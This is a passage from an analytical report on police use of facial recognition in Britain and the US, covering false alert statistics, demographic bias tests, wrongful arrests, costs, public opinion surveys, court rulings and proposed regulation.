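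The false alert rate tells a passer-by how likely the system is to flag them by mistake. The false share tells an officer who has just received an alert how likely it is to be wrong. A tiny false alert rate can go with a large false share, because wanted people are rare. Let w be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, T the share of those people whom the software recognises, and F the false alert rate among everyone else. Then

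false share = F(1 − w) ÷ [F(1 − w) + Tw]

Suppose a million people pass a camera, and the software recognises 89 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other people.

| Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 890 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 89 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. The number of alerts also explains most of the difference between Perth and London. Western Australia's false alert rate was about twice the Met's, but its false share was more than six times as high because its cameras raised only 21 alerts per 100,000 faces, against the Met's 69. British Transport Police reported one false match in over 500,000 faces, a lower rate than any in the table. But it had no confirmed correct match by August, so its false share may well have been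 100 per cent.

All these figures include only the mistakes that police recognised. If a flagged person disappears into the crowd before officers can check who they are, nobody knows whether the alert was right.

### Wanted people the cameras miss

Police records contain even less information about missed matches, because the software logs nothing when it fails to recognise a wanted person. To count misses, researchers have to run a test with people whose movements they know.

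Mansfield ran such a test for the Met and South Wales Police with 405 volunteers, mostly acting extras and some police cadets. They walked through the crowds at five real deployments in July and August 2022, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Their faces were not on the police watchlists on those days, so no officer would stop them. Mansfield's team later replayed the video against a test watchlist that included the volunteers and about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people.

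At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers who walked past, up from 72 per cent for an earlier version. If the Met's cameras also recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist who walked past in 2026, they would have missed about 350, based on the roughly 2,860 alerts not recorded as false.

The true number is probably higher. The Met uses a threshold of 0.64, which misses more people, and the volunteers were photographed at about the time of the test, whereas a custody photograph may be many years old. The volunteers were also told to walk through the zone where the cameras could recognise them, but a thief who sees the signs can look down or cross the road.

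The system recognised 83 per cent of volunteers under 20, compared with 90 per cent of the rest. This could matter for street robbery, since some robbers are teenagers. But age alone may not explain the difference, because all the volunteers under 18 came on the busiest day and taller people sometimes hid them from the camera.

### The claim that the software is "equitable"

Among the six groups that Mansfield compared by sex and ethnicity, Asian women had the highest recognition rate and Black women the lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. A lower recognition rate also does not disadvantage wanted people who do not want to be found. False alerts are the greater concern for the public, and the result for those depended on the threshold.

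| Threshold | Volunteers wrongly matched with someone on the large watchlist |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.62 | One |
| 0.60 | Seven, with no statistically significant imbalance between groups |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More, with a statistically significant excess of Black people |

Mansfield therefore advised police to use 0.6 or above where possible. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, claimed only that some settings showed no statistically significant difference between groups. Computer Weekly reported that both forces reaffirmed their commitment to the technology after the results. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, groups such as Big Brother Watch argued that the software was still not accurate enough and complained that an early release of the results gave no breakdown by ethnicity.

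Under the study's criteria, a system was equitable if any difference between groups was not statistically significant, which is a weak standard when errors are so few. Black people made up about 29 per cent of the volunteers in the three main ethnic groups. By a simple calculation, the imbalance would have been significant only if at least five of the seven people wrongly matched at 0.6 were Black. If Black people were twice as likely as others to be falsely matched, a test of this size would detect the difference only about 15 per cent of the time.

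The results at lower thresholds are more informative because they include more errors. They suggest that the software gives higher scores to pairs of Black strangers than to pairs of White or Asian strangers. Raising the threshold removes most false matches, but the rest could still fall mainly on Black people.

The threshold greatly affects the number of errors. Mansfield estimated one false alert for about every 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 10,000. The false alert rate rises in proportion to the length of the list. In 2026 the Met scanned 4.65 million faces against lists of about 17,900 names, which would have produced about 1,400 false alerts at 0.6. The Met recorded 17 at 0.64. The estimate for 0.6 comes from very few volunteers, but its error would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

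### What eight false alerts out of ten can show

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met said the sample was too small to make the imbalance statistically meaningful. Whether that is right depends on what share of the 3 million faces belonged to Black people, which the Met has not measured. For several assumed shares, the table gives the probability that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if the software were equally likely to flag anyone by mistake.

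| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more in ten | Risk to a Black passer-by compared with others, on the actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (share of London's population in 2021) | 1 in 260,000 | 26 times |
| 30% | 1 in 630 | 9 times |
| 40% | 1 in 80 | 6 times |
| 50% | 1 in 18 | 4 times |

Ten alerts can be enough to show an imbalance this large. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless about half of all the people scanned were Black. But the Met is right that ten alerts are too few to measure the size of the imbalance. The data are compatible with Black people making up anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent of false alerts in the long run.

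Another possible explanation is the make-up of the watchlist. Software usually confuses people who look somewhat alike, so a Black passer-by is more likely to be falsely matched if the list contains many Black faces. Suppose that the crowd is 30 per cent Black, 50 per cent White and 20 per cent Asian, that the list is 45, 40 and 15 per cent respectively, and that false matches occur only within each group and equally often per comparison. Black people would then account for 37 per cent of false alerts rather than 30 per cent. Even so, the chance that they would account for at least eight of ten false alerts would be only about 1 in 140.

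The ten alerts may not be independent either. In Mansfield's test of photograph searches, the pictures of one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different people. If one person set off several of the eight alerts, the evidence of a general bias would be weaker. The Met could check this. It could also nearly triple the sample by publishing the ethnicity of the people in the 17 false alerts of 2026.

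The risk of a false match remains small for any one person. If 30 per cent of the faces were Black, the system wrongly flagged about one in every 110,000 Black faces, compared with one in a million of the others.

### Whom the police choose to scan

Even software that is equally accurate for every group can produce more false alerts for one group if police use it more where that group lives. In a city with two districts of equal size, for example, Black people might be 40 per cent of residents in one and 10 per cent in the other, or 25 per cent overall. If police hold three-quarters of their deployments in the first district, with crowds of equal size drawn from local people, Black people will make up 32.5 per cent of the faces scanned. On average, a Black resident is then about 1.4 times as likely as other residents to be scanned and to trigger a false alert.

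The Met chooses hotspots by their crime figures rather than by who lives there. But Croydon, where it deployed most in 2026, has a larger share of Black residents than London as a whole, so the 30 per cent row in the table above may be more accurate than the London average. Deploying in such places could explain a moderate imbalance in false alerts, but it could explain eight in ten only if the crowds were very different from London's population.

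Better figures exist for operator-initiated searches, in which officers choose whom to photograph with a phone. In 2025 South Wales officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, including two under 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). People from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those scanned, but about 7 per cent of the area's population and 11 per cent of those arrested. They were about four times as likely as White people to be scanned relative to their share of the population, and 2.6 times as likely relative to their share of arrests.

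If officers had chosen people in the same proportions as arrests, they would have scanned about 30 people from ethnic minorities instead of 65. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The software can't have caused it, because officers decide whom to photograph before any search begins. In Mansfield's test, phone searches found the right person every time in every group. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach. Some of the difference could have an innocent cause, such as officers scanning more visitors whose identity they couldn't otherwise check, but the force would have to show that.

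The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and federal regulators later banned it from doing so for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl.

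### Tests of retrospective software

Mansfield also ran about 4,000 retrospective searches with the software that the Met and South Wales Police use. The right person came top of the list every time, out of more than 178,000 images. But the searches were easier than most real ones. Everyone was in the database, none of the pictures showed a masked face, and the volunteers had posed for the pictures or taken selfies, which are often much better than stills from street cameras.

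The national system, the Police National Database, used different software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a National Physical Laboratory evaluation reports that searches returned the right person more than 99 per cent of the time if that person was in the library. But at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office argues that checks by trained staff and investigators reduce the risk of pursuing the wrong person.

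The department commissioned the tests in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

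The database also ran an old version of Cognitec's software, although the company had since released better ones. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear gains between 2018 and 2024 in American government tests of errors by demographic group, so at least some of the bias was probably avoidable.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's separate *Summary* (2025) reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. As with the live software, if the test produced few errors, it could have missed a real difference between groups.

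More accurate software cannot identify an offender whose face is not in the library. Suppose that staff run 1,000 searches, the offender is in the library in 600 of them, and staff correctly identify 500. In the other 400 searches, all the faces the software returns belong to the wrong person, and staff mistakenly approve one 5 per cent of the time. That produces 20 wrong leads, about 4 per cent of the total. If only 200 of the 1,000 offenders were in the library, the same success and error rates would make about 19 per cent of leads wrong. First-time offenders are less likely to be in the library, so a force that searches for more of them will send detectives after more innocent people, even if its staff are just as careful.

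### How a wrong match becomes a stop or an arrest

In February 2024 a live camera near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker on his way home from volunteering with a group that tries to get knives off the streets. Officers told him he was wanted. He showed them identification, but they asked for his fingerprints and warned that they could arrest him. They let him go after 20 to 30 minutes. He and the director of Big Brother Watch later brought the unsuccessful High Court challenge to the Met's policy.

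Most of the harm came after the software's mistake, when officers went on treating him as a suspect despite his documents. Their confidence is understandable. If only one alert in 200 is false, an officer will usually be right to trust the alert over a man who says he is someone else, since wanted people also say that. But most officers will then rarely see a false alert, so they will get little practice in recognising one.

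The human check can be unreliable. In the early London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers filtered out at most 16 of 30 false alerts before stopping anyone. The sample was small, and officers may be less suspicious of alerts today than they were then, when most alerts were wrong.

In 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a retrospective facial recognition search on a picture from the shop's camera, and it returned the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who is Black, as a possible match. Detectives put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

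The line-up relied on the same resemblance as the search, so it wasn't independent evidence. A search picks out the people who look most like the thief from among millions. If one of them then appears beside five people chosen in the ordinary way, a witness is likely to choose the lookalike, whether or not he did it. A phone record, a receipt or a fingerprint would have been better evidence because none of them depends on appearance. Detroit's 2024 rules, which followed a settlement with Williams, forbid such line-ups.

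Porcha Woodruff's arrest shows how detectives can overlook even obvious signs that a match is wrong. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking after a bad match, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

The federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. That is few compared with the number of searches, since New York's police alone ran over 22,000 in three years. But nine is a minimum, because someone who is arrested and released may never learn that a search led police to them, and an innocent person who pleads guilty would not be counted. In Britain, Computer Weekly reports that South Wales Police say the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest there and that they have had no false alerts for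 several years. The claim about alerts is plausible, given how accurate the software is with a short watchlist. Wrongful arrests after retrospective searches are harder to rule out unless the force follows each case to its end.

### What inspectors and the regulator found

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective searches. The Home Office had asked for the inspection because of the bias in the national software. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, some investigators didn't know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence, and some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

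These findings undermine the Home Office's main defence of the biased software, which was that trained people would catch its mistakes. Staff also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so search results may have included people who should not have been in the library.

The inspectors referred only to "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", so it is unclear how common the failures are. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police don't log their use of retrospective searches, so people could wrongly become suspects without realising why. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, stressed that the inspectors had also recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

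The ICO's audits, which test whether forces comply with data protection law, found the same weakness. Its audit of the Met, published in November 2026, made 29 recommendations, including urgent ones on retrospective searches. Earlier audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, an average of about 21 per force, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Those earlier audits found better compliance for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

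The number of recommendations is a poor way to rank forces, because it mixes legal failings with advice on good practice and doesn't measure how many people police wrongly investigated. The regulator and the inspectorate both found serious problems with retrospective searches, although most of the public argument is about live cameras. A live system produces a log of alerts and outcomes that outsiders can check, but a retrospective search happens in an office, and a wrong result may come to light only if the suspect has an alibi and a persistent lawyer.

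Live systems need checking too. Essex Police found possible accuracy and bias risks and paused their live deployments before the regulator's auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). For retrospective searches, forces could start by recording the quality of each picture, the ethnicity of each person staff approve as a match, and whether later evidence confirmed or cleared that person. Forces could then calculate the share of approved matches that were wrong, a figure equivalent to the share of live alerts that are false.

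## Whether the benefits justify the cost and the intrusion

The Met scanned about 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, and made about 1,130 arrests with live facial recognition. That is roughly 3,700 scans for each arrest. The two sides largely agree on these numbers but disagree about how much a scan harms the person scanned and how much an arrest benefits everyone else.

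Supporters think the scan is barely an intrusion. Nobody has to stop or show a document, and if there is no match, the system deletes the template at once and blurs the person's image. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The comparison fits retrospective searches better than live ones, because police compare DNA from a crime scene with samples from people they have arrested and don't take samples from every passer-by.

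Supporters also compare facial recognition with the other ways police look for wanted people, such as visiting relatives, publishing photographs or stopping people who fit a description. These methods also produce mistakes, and being searched in the street is more intrusive than being scanned. This is a good argument if facial recognition replaces such methods, but not if police add it to them. In central Croydon in 2026, police used the cameras, extra patrols and regular stop and search at the same time.

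Garbett argues that live facial recognition reverses the presumption of innocence. She compares walking past a camera to standing in an identification parade, or having a fingerprint scanned to continue down the street. In law, the presumption means that prosecutors have to prove guilt, and a scan doesn't change that. Garbett uses the phrase more broadly to mean that police should not spy on people they don't suspect of anything. But a patrol officer who searches a crowd for a face from the morning briefing also checks people he doesn't suspect. The main difference is scale, since an officer might remember 20 faces and the Met's lists hold about 17,900.

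Her objection is stronger once the system raises an alert, because the person then has to convince officers that they have done nothing wrong. Shaun Thompson had to do this after a false match, and the Met has since paid him a settlement. Correct matches can also lead to stops that find nothing. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, while the other 79 were apparently obeying their conditions.

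Big Brother Watch mainly fears a future in which cameras act as identity checkpoints on every street corner. Deleting templates only partly addresses this, because a single van can still record that someone on the watchlist was in Croydon on Tuesday afternoon. If every street camera in London had the software, police could follow that person across the city, and a later government could put different people on the list. Neither is happening now, so these risks are a reason for legal limits on watchlists and camera networks, but they do not show that today's deployments do serious harm.

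### Who would stay away

Critics also say that the cameras discourage lawful activities, such as attending a protest. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, says she has avoided events because of them. The best figures come from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. It asked whether knowing that police were using live facial recognition in a public area would affect their decision to enter it.

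| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It would make no difference | 67% |
| Would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there | 17% |
| Would avoid it completely | 4% |
| Would be more willing to enter | 8% |
| Unsure | 5% |

People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid the area or consider doing so. According to Garbett, a 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises City Hall, similarly found that younger people and people from Asian, Black and Mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would stay away from events with live facial recognition.

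If people did what they say, the 4 per cent alone would mean about 650 people staying away from an average London deployment, which scans around 15,800 faces and leads to about five arrests. Some of the 8 per cent might come in their place. But people often don't do what they say in surveys, and most would not know about the cameras in advance. Among respondents who had heard of police using facial recognition, only 11 per cent had heard of it in their own area. Shops and councils already count passers-by in many town centres, so researchers could compare the counts on days with and without cameras.

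The cameras can deter thieves or discourage lawful visitors only if people know about them. More signs and publicity would probably increase both effects. A police force that claims a large deterrent effect should not assume that everyone else ignores the cameras. Critics who think the cameras keep many people away should consider that some of those people may be thieves.

### What the cameras cost

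In 2023 the Met estimated that it had spent £500,000 on software and hardware for live facial recognition. Garbett obtained little other information on costs. The Mayor told her that the force doesn't collate specific costs because it uses the technology to support wider operations rather than as a standalone tactic. Nobody had submitted a business case, probably because the spending did not count as new investment. Garbett objects that the health service could not introduce a new treatment on that basis.

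National spending is larger. The Home Office spent £12.6 million on facial recognition in one year, including £2.8 million on live systems, and £6.6 million the next year. It has also announced £11 million to triple the number of vans. If that money covers the 40 vans promised in January 2026, each van costs £275,000.

Even so, equipment is probably a small part of the total cost. A van that lasts five years and makes 150 deployments a year costs about £370 per deployment. The average London deployment in 2026 lasted five hours. If it took 20 officers, the same guess as before, and each cost £50 an hour, which is also a guess, the staff cost would be £5,000. At that rate, the 295 deployments between January and mid-October would have cost about £1.5 million in officer time, three times the Met's estimate for all its equipment up to 2023. That is a little over £1,000 per arrest, or twice that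 per additional arrest if police would soon have caught half of the people anyway.

The Mayor's explanation for the missing costs also affects the claimed benefits. If the officers would have been on the street anyway, it is reasonable to leave their wages out of the cost of facial recognition. But then any crime they prevent just by being visible isn't a benefit of facial recognition either, so the Met cannot leave out their wages and still credit the cameras with the whole fall in crime in Croydon.

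### A rough American calculation

Taliaferro attempted a cost-benefit calculation from the rise in vandalism after the Massachusetts bans. The thesis, which rounds the rise to 4.5 offences a month per 100,000 people, or 54 a year, values each offence at $2,661, the FBI's estimate of the average loss from a burglary. Taliaferro estimated that keeping facial recognition would save $122,094 a year, and compared this with the $300,000 that Detroit paid Robert Williams for his wrongful arrest, plus legal fees. The saving equals the expected cost if the chance of such a mistake is about 33 per cent each year.

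The inputs give a saving of $143,694 (54 × $2,661). The calculation error matters less than the uncertainty in the vandalism estimate. Across that estimate's 95 per cent interval, the result ranges from a loss of about $23,000 a year to a saving of about $294,000. Taliaferro treats the burglary figure as an upper limit, since most vandalism probably costs less.

The calculation also leaves out the other offences. Burglaries fell by an estimated 1.873 a month per 100,000 people after the bans. That result wasn't statistically significant, but counting it in the same way as the vandalism figure would cancel about $60,000 of the saving. The calculation doesn't include the price of the software or detectives' time either, and it compares a saving per 100,000 people with a payment by a whole city. Detroit has over 600,000 residents, so at the same rate it would save more than $850,000 a year,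 enough to cover two such settlements.

Taliaferro concludes that the costs would far outweigh the benefits if the calculation included the value people place on not being watched. That may be true, but the thesis doesn't estimate this value. It also cites a 2022 survey by Rainie and colleagues in which 46 per cent of American adults thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea and 27 per cent a bad one. People can dislike surveillance in general and still accept this form of it.

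### Cameras compared with ordinary patrols

The realistic alternative to a live deployment is the same officers patrolling the same hotspot without cameras. A proper comparison would need the following figures for both.

| Figure needed | What is known about London deployments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officer hours, including preparation and time in custody suites | Nothing published |
| Equipment and software | £500,000 by 2023, nothing later |
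| Street crimes prevented, there and nearby | No measurement |
| Arrests | About 5 per deployment |
| Share of those arrests that police would have made anyway | No measurement |
| Court and prison costs | Nothing published |
| Alerts that led to no action | About 3.6 per deployment |
| Faces scanned | About 15,800 per deployment |

The last figure would be zero for the patrol, but the researchers would have to count the people officers stopped and searched without finding anything.

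An invented example shows which of these figures matter most. Suppose that a patrol costs £5,000 an afternoon, that the street would otherwise have one street crime in that time, and that the patrol cuts crime by 35 per cent, as the crackdowns in Fortaleza did. Each crime prevented then costs about £14,300. Adding a camera van costs £370 for equipment and, say, £500 for two operators. To prevent crime as cheaply as the patrol does, the cameras would need to prevent

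£870 ÷ £14,300 ≈ 0.06 extra crimes per deployment

or one for every 16 deployments. Five arrests could achieve that through custody alone. If the people arrested spend six weeks in custody on average and would each have committed one offence every two years, the five arrests prevent about 0.3 offences. Prison places are expensive, however, and a full comparison would have to count them.

The result changes if the cameras need more officers than a patrol would. Suppose ten officers could produce the same 35 per cent fall and the other ten only deal with alerts. The cameras then cost an extra £3,370 per deployment and would have to prevent about 0.5 extra crimes to match the smaller patrol's cost of only about £7,100 per crime prevented. The Met could narrow this range considerably by publishing how many officers attend and what they do.

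The comparison also has to include the intrusion on people who are scanned. If the average passer-by would pay 10p to avoid being scanned, the intrusion at one deployment costs £1,580, or about £310 per arrest. At £1 a person, it costs over £3,000 per arrest. Nobody knows the right figure, and many people would pay nothing or welcome the scan. But small harms to many people can add up, as can small reductions in many people's risk of robbery.

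### What the opinion surveys asked

In the Home Office survey, 64 per cent of people supported police use of facial recognition, 11 per cent opposed it and about a quarter took neither side. Most of the support was mild, as only 14 per cent of all respondents supported it strongly. The sample was good, because researchers drew it at random from a panel, 40 per cent of those invited took part, and the researchers weighted the results by age, sex and region. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, though people who distrust the police may have been less willing to answer a Home Office survey.

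That question covered all types of facial recognition. For live facial recognition, the survey described a police van that scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist, and an officer who reviews a match to "a suspect" before approaching the person. Of those asked, 24 per cent thought this was always acceptable, 35 per cent usually, 29 per cent sometimes and 8 per cent never. The official summary's figure of 88 per cent who found it "acceptable" therefore includes many people who would allow it only in some circumstances. The description did not mention how long the watchlists are, or that they include people under court orders who are not suspected of a new offence.

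The Met puts public support at about 80 per cent, but the Home Office results show that such a figure depends on what counts as support. In those results, 59 per cent thought live use always or usually acceptable, rising to 88 per cent if "sometimes" is included. Support also varied by location. Live facial recognition was acceptable to 81 per cent at airports and 61 per cent in shopping centres and high streets, but only 37 per cent in residential streets. For high-crime areas, 79 per cent thought it always or usually acceptable, against 36 per cent for low-crime areas, which gives some support to the Met's policy of choosing hotspots.

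The Ethics Panel's 2019 research found a similar pattern. Counter Terror Business reports that just over 57 per cent of the Londoners the panel surveyed found police use of facial recognition acceptable, but about 83 per cent supported it for finding serious offenders. Half thought it would make them feel safer, and more than a third had concerns about privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, concluded in *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) that public support depended on limits and safeguards. Support for finding serious offenders is therefore weak evidence of support for a watchlist that can include anyone who has missed a court date.

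Support for facial recognition varied widely with trust in the police. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent of those who trusted the police completely supported it, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all. Although 75 per cent of respondents thought it made catching criminals easier, only 23 per cent said it made them feel personally safer. Neither answer is evidence about crime, because most respondents had heard little or nothing about police use of the technology and could hardly have known whether robberies fell.

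### How courts weigh evidence of benefit

The European Convention on Human Rights, which British law incorporates, protects private life in Article 8. Police may interfere with it only if clear rules govern what they do and the interference is proportionate. To judge proportionality, British courts usually ask four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve that aim?
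3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve it as well?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the effect on people's rights?

How much evidence of benefit police need depends on the aim they claim. Arrest records are some evidence that facial recognition finds wanted people, but they don't show that it reduces robbery. The Met's policy lists both finding people on watchlists and deterring crime as aims. *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (London City Hall, 2019) lists five conditions for using live facial recognition, and the first is that the overall benefits to public safety are great enough.

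The first major ruling came in 2020, after Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal found the force's use of facial recognition unlawful because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the effect on data protection properly or do enough to check the software for bias. But the court rejected Bridges's argument that the use was disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on him was very small, and that scanning many other people did not give it more weight. An economist who counted a cost of 10p for each passer-by would disagree, because the total would grow with the number of people scanned. If courts continue to take the judges' view, scanning more people will not by itself make a deployment disproportionate.

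Thompson and Carlo's case against the Met was narrower. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued only that the force's policy on live facial recognition gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. They accepted that police may use the technology in principle, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim because they found the policy's rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

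The judges refused to admit two expert reports by Professor Utley on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras, because they did not help settle whether the policy was lawful. The ruling therefore does not establish that live facial recognition reduces crime or that its benefits justify the intrusion. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that the court did not examine whether any particular deployment was proportionate, and declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras like those in Croydon. He thinks the claimants missed an opportunity by hardly developing their argument about race discrimination.

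One dispute in the case was about geography. Big Brother Watch says that its expert evidence showed police could use the cameras across the vast majority of London, whereas the policy limits hotspots to about a quarter of the small areas in each police district. Both descriptions could be roughly right. Someone who walks three kilometres crosses about eight areas 400 metres wide. If a quarter of all areas qualified and were scattered at random, the chance of crossing at least one would be

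1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 0.9

Hotspots tend to cluster, so the true chance is lower, but many people could still meet a camera on an ordinary journey.

Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for it. No appeal ruling appears to have followed so far.

### Rules in the European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition since February 2025, with some exceptions. A 2023 summary that Garbett quotes describes these as searching for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing a specific terrorist threat, and searching for suspects in listed serious crimes, including murder, rape and armed robbery. The final Act also allows searches for missing people. National law must permit the use, and police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

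These rules exclude most street crime. Police could not use the cameras to find a pickpocket, an unarmed phone snatcher, or someone wanted only for missing a court date over a theft. The closest British parallel is the British Transport Police trial, which used a narrow watchlist and produced no confirmed matches. A shorter watchlist leads to fewer stops, but the cameras still scan every passer-by, so the number of scans per arrest goes up. The EU's approach makes more sense if police use the cameras rarely, when they have reason to think a particular dangerous person is nearby.

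Britain is taking a more permissive route. The government's consultation on a new law closed on 12 February 2026. It had promised to respond within 12 weeks but took about 38, publishing the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) on 4 November. In it, the government said it would introduce specific legal powers for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. In extreme cases, the oversight body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Software would need independent testing for bias, and a legal code of practice would set standards for every force.

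Under the plans, police could use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence. The Home Office says this means when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". Long watchlists make that test very easy to pass. The Met's average deployment in 2026 produced about ten alerts, so wanted people could be present on almost any busy street. A stricter rule could require intelligence about particular people, or about a type of offender who causes the area's main crime problem.

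Some supporters of a law disagree about how restrictive it should be. Big Brother Watch would reserve facial recognition for the most serious cases. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, prefers a layered system in which an act of Parliament sets the general rules and main safeguards, and secondary legislation adds detailed ones for particular uses. This system would be easier to adjust if a trial showed that the cameras reduced robbery in town centres but not elsewhere. In its earlier options assessment, the Home Office was unsure whether the law should make the seriousness of an offence a deciding factor.

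William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use of the technology works. By mid-November the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

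The options assessment gives a partial and disappointing answer to Webster's second question. The Home Office would consider a review once the law had been in force for at least three years, and would judge the law's success mainly by how the public, the police and other interested groups reacted. It also planned to collect data on how often forces used the technology, but its review plan did not mention measuring crime.
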